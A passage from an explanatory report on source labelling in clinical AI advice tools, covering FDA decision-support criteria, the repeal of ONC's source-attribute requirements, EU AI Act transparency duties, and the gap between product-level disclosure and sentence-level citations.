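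The third design is the only one that shows readers when no source was found for a statement. Without it, readers may mistake an uncited statement for common knowledge that needs no citation. The label should name what was searched, for example "No source found in the 2026 cardiology guidelines", because a broader search might still find a source. It should also not imply that the statement is false, just as "not entailed" does not mean "false" in an ontology.

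These designs work best together because colour shows the doctor where to look, the passage makes the check quick, and the warning marks statements that the tool has no passage for. None of this evidence compares the combination with simpler labels, so developers should test it using planted errors, the method Irons and colleagues used.

### The FDA's four tests

The US exclusion of some decision-support software from device regulation depends on four criteria, which the FDA interprets in guidance issued on 29 January 2026:

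1. The software is not meant to acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information, such as patient data, studies and guidelines.
3. It is meant to support or provide recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them.

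The software must meet all four. The guidance itself is not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used. The software or its labelling should also state the intended users and patients and the required input. The output should give relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. Users should be able to identify and obtain the underlying sources, for example a guideline with its date or version. The FDA suggests putting the information that matters most to the decision first and offering further detail on request, to avoid overloading users. It also says some developers may need usability tests.

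The FDA considers software for urgent decisions to fail this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. Covington notes that the agency moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth without specifying when a decision is time-critical. The FDA's examples give some indication, since it does not intend to enforce device rules for a tool that predicts future cardiovascular risk from certain routine data but does intend to enforce them for one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

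Under the second criterion, the FDA accepts peer-reviewed studies, clinical guidelines and similar information that someone has independently verified as accurate and not missing anything essential. For example, the FDA treats software that drafts a radiology report summary with a guideline-based diagnosis as a device if nobody can verify that its information comes from well-understood and accepted sources. A tool that relies on unvetted web pages would therefore have a weak claim to the exclusion.

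Sources also need to be current. Another FDA example is software that recommends how to use a prescription drug in line with its current approved labelling. If the labelling for drug X changed from 40 mg to 20 mg, a tool that still recommended 40 mg would no longer fit that example, even if it cited its old source accurately.

This exclusion does not cover software that gives such recommendations to patients or caregivers. The FDA considers that software a device, although it chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

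Under the fourth criterion, the software must be intended to let professionals review the basis for a recommendation, but the developer does not have to prove that they do. A developer could offer a model-written rationale as that basis. The CSIRO results suggest that readers may then miss more errors than if they had seen the source. A usability test that measures only satisfaction would not detect this, so it should also measure how many planted errors users catch.

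### US source attributes and their repeal

Separate US rules apply to electronic health records. ONC, the government health IT office, runs a certification programme that hospitals rely on to take part in certain Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software with predictive tools, such as an alert for sepsis, has had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these attributes cover who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, and how its developers validated and maintain it. The rules also covered simpler tools based on published evidence. For these tools, the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health IT association, lists a bibliographic citation, the developer, the funding source, the release and revision dates, and whether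 the tool uses data on demographics, social circumstances or health status. The software could display the attributes directly or behind a link.

ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask developers and hospital leaders to "show me the source attributes!" Two years later, ONC decided to stop requiring these attributes for predictive tools. According to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the proposed rule, known as HTI-5, would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and all requirements for AI "model cards", another name for the lists of attributes. The final rule removes only 14 criteria, according to Nonalgorithmic, but it still drops the 31 attributes and a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress on the rule, gives the main effective date as 28 December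 2026, so the attributes are still mandatory in early December.

Nonalgorithmic reports three reasons for the repeal: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and ONC considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some commenters argued that the main readers had always been the hospital staff who buy tools and oversee their safety, not clinicians at the bedside.

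A model card is the same for every patient, so a doctor has little reason to open it during an appointment. A purchasing committee reads it once, before the hospital commits to a product, and can later compare the tool's performance with the developer's claims. Low use by clinicians is therefore weak evidence that the cards were useless. Relying on the FDA would also leave a gap, because its device review doesn't cover many of the tools inside health records.

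Hospitals can still require the same information in their contracts, and Nonalgorithmic advises requiring it at each model update. It also recommends recording how often staff override a tool. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians' review. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. A similar log for an advice tool could record which sources doctors opened and which recommendations they rejected.

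### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves certain listed purposes, such as screening job applicants, or if it belongs to a regulated product, such as a medical device, that an independent body must assess. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to stay aware of automation bias. Neither article requires the system to give a source for each statement.

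Under the original Act, these duties were to start in August 2026 for the listed purposes and August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. Developers should check the current law for the dates.

### A disclosed product and an unlabelled sentence

Most of these duties require a description of the product as a whole. That was enough for older decision-support tools, many of which did one thing. If an alert always warns about the same two drugs, based on the same guideline, one citation covers every warning. But a language model can produce thousands of different statements from thousands of documents, and a reader can't tell from a list of those documents which one a given sentence is based on.

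The developers of a tool for drug X could accurately disclose that it draws on an ontology, regulators' notices and selected websites, and publish its funding, test results and known risks. But a doctor who sees "40 mg" in its advice would still not know whether the figure came from the regulator, an entry last checked in 2023 or the model's training data. A source label on that sentence would let the doctor find out in seconds.

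Source labels on individual sentences can't replace disclosure about the whole product. Even a perfect citation for one dose doesn't show a hospital how often the tool gets doses wrong, which patients its developers tested it on, or whether drug advertisements pay for it.

The FDA's guidance comes closest to covering both. It recommends providing information about the product as a whole, sources that users can identify, and facts about the individual patient. These recommendations are voluntary, and they don't include a source for every statement. A developer could offer a general list of guidelines and argue that the professional can review the basis of the advice. A usability test could show whether the professional can find the right paragraph before the next patient arrives.
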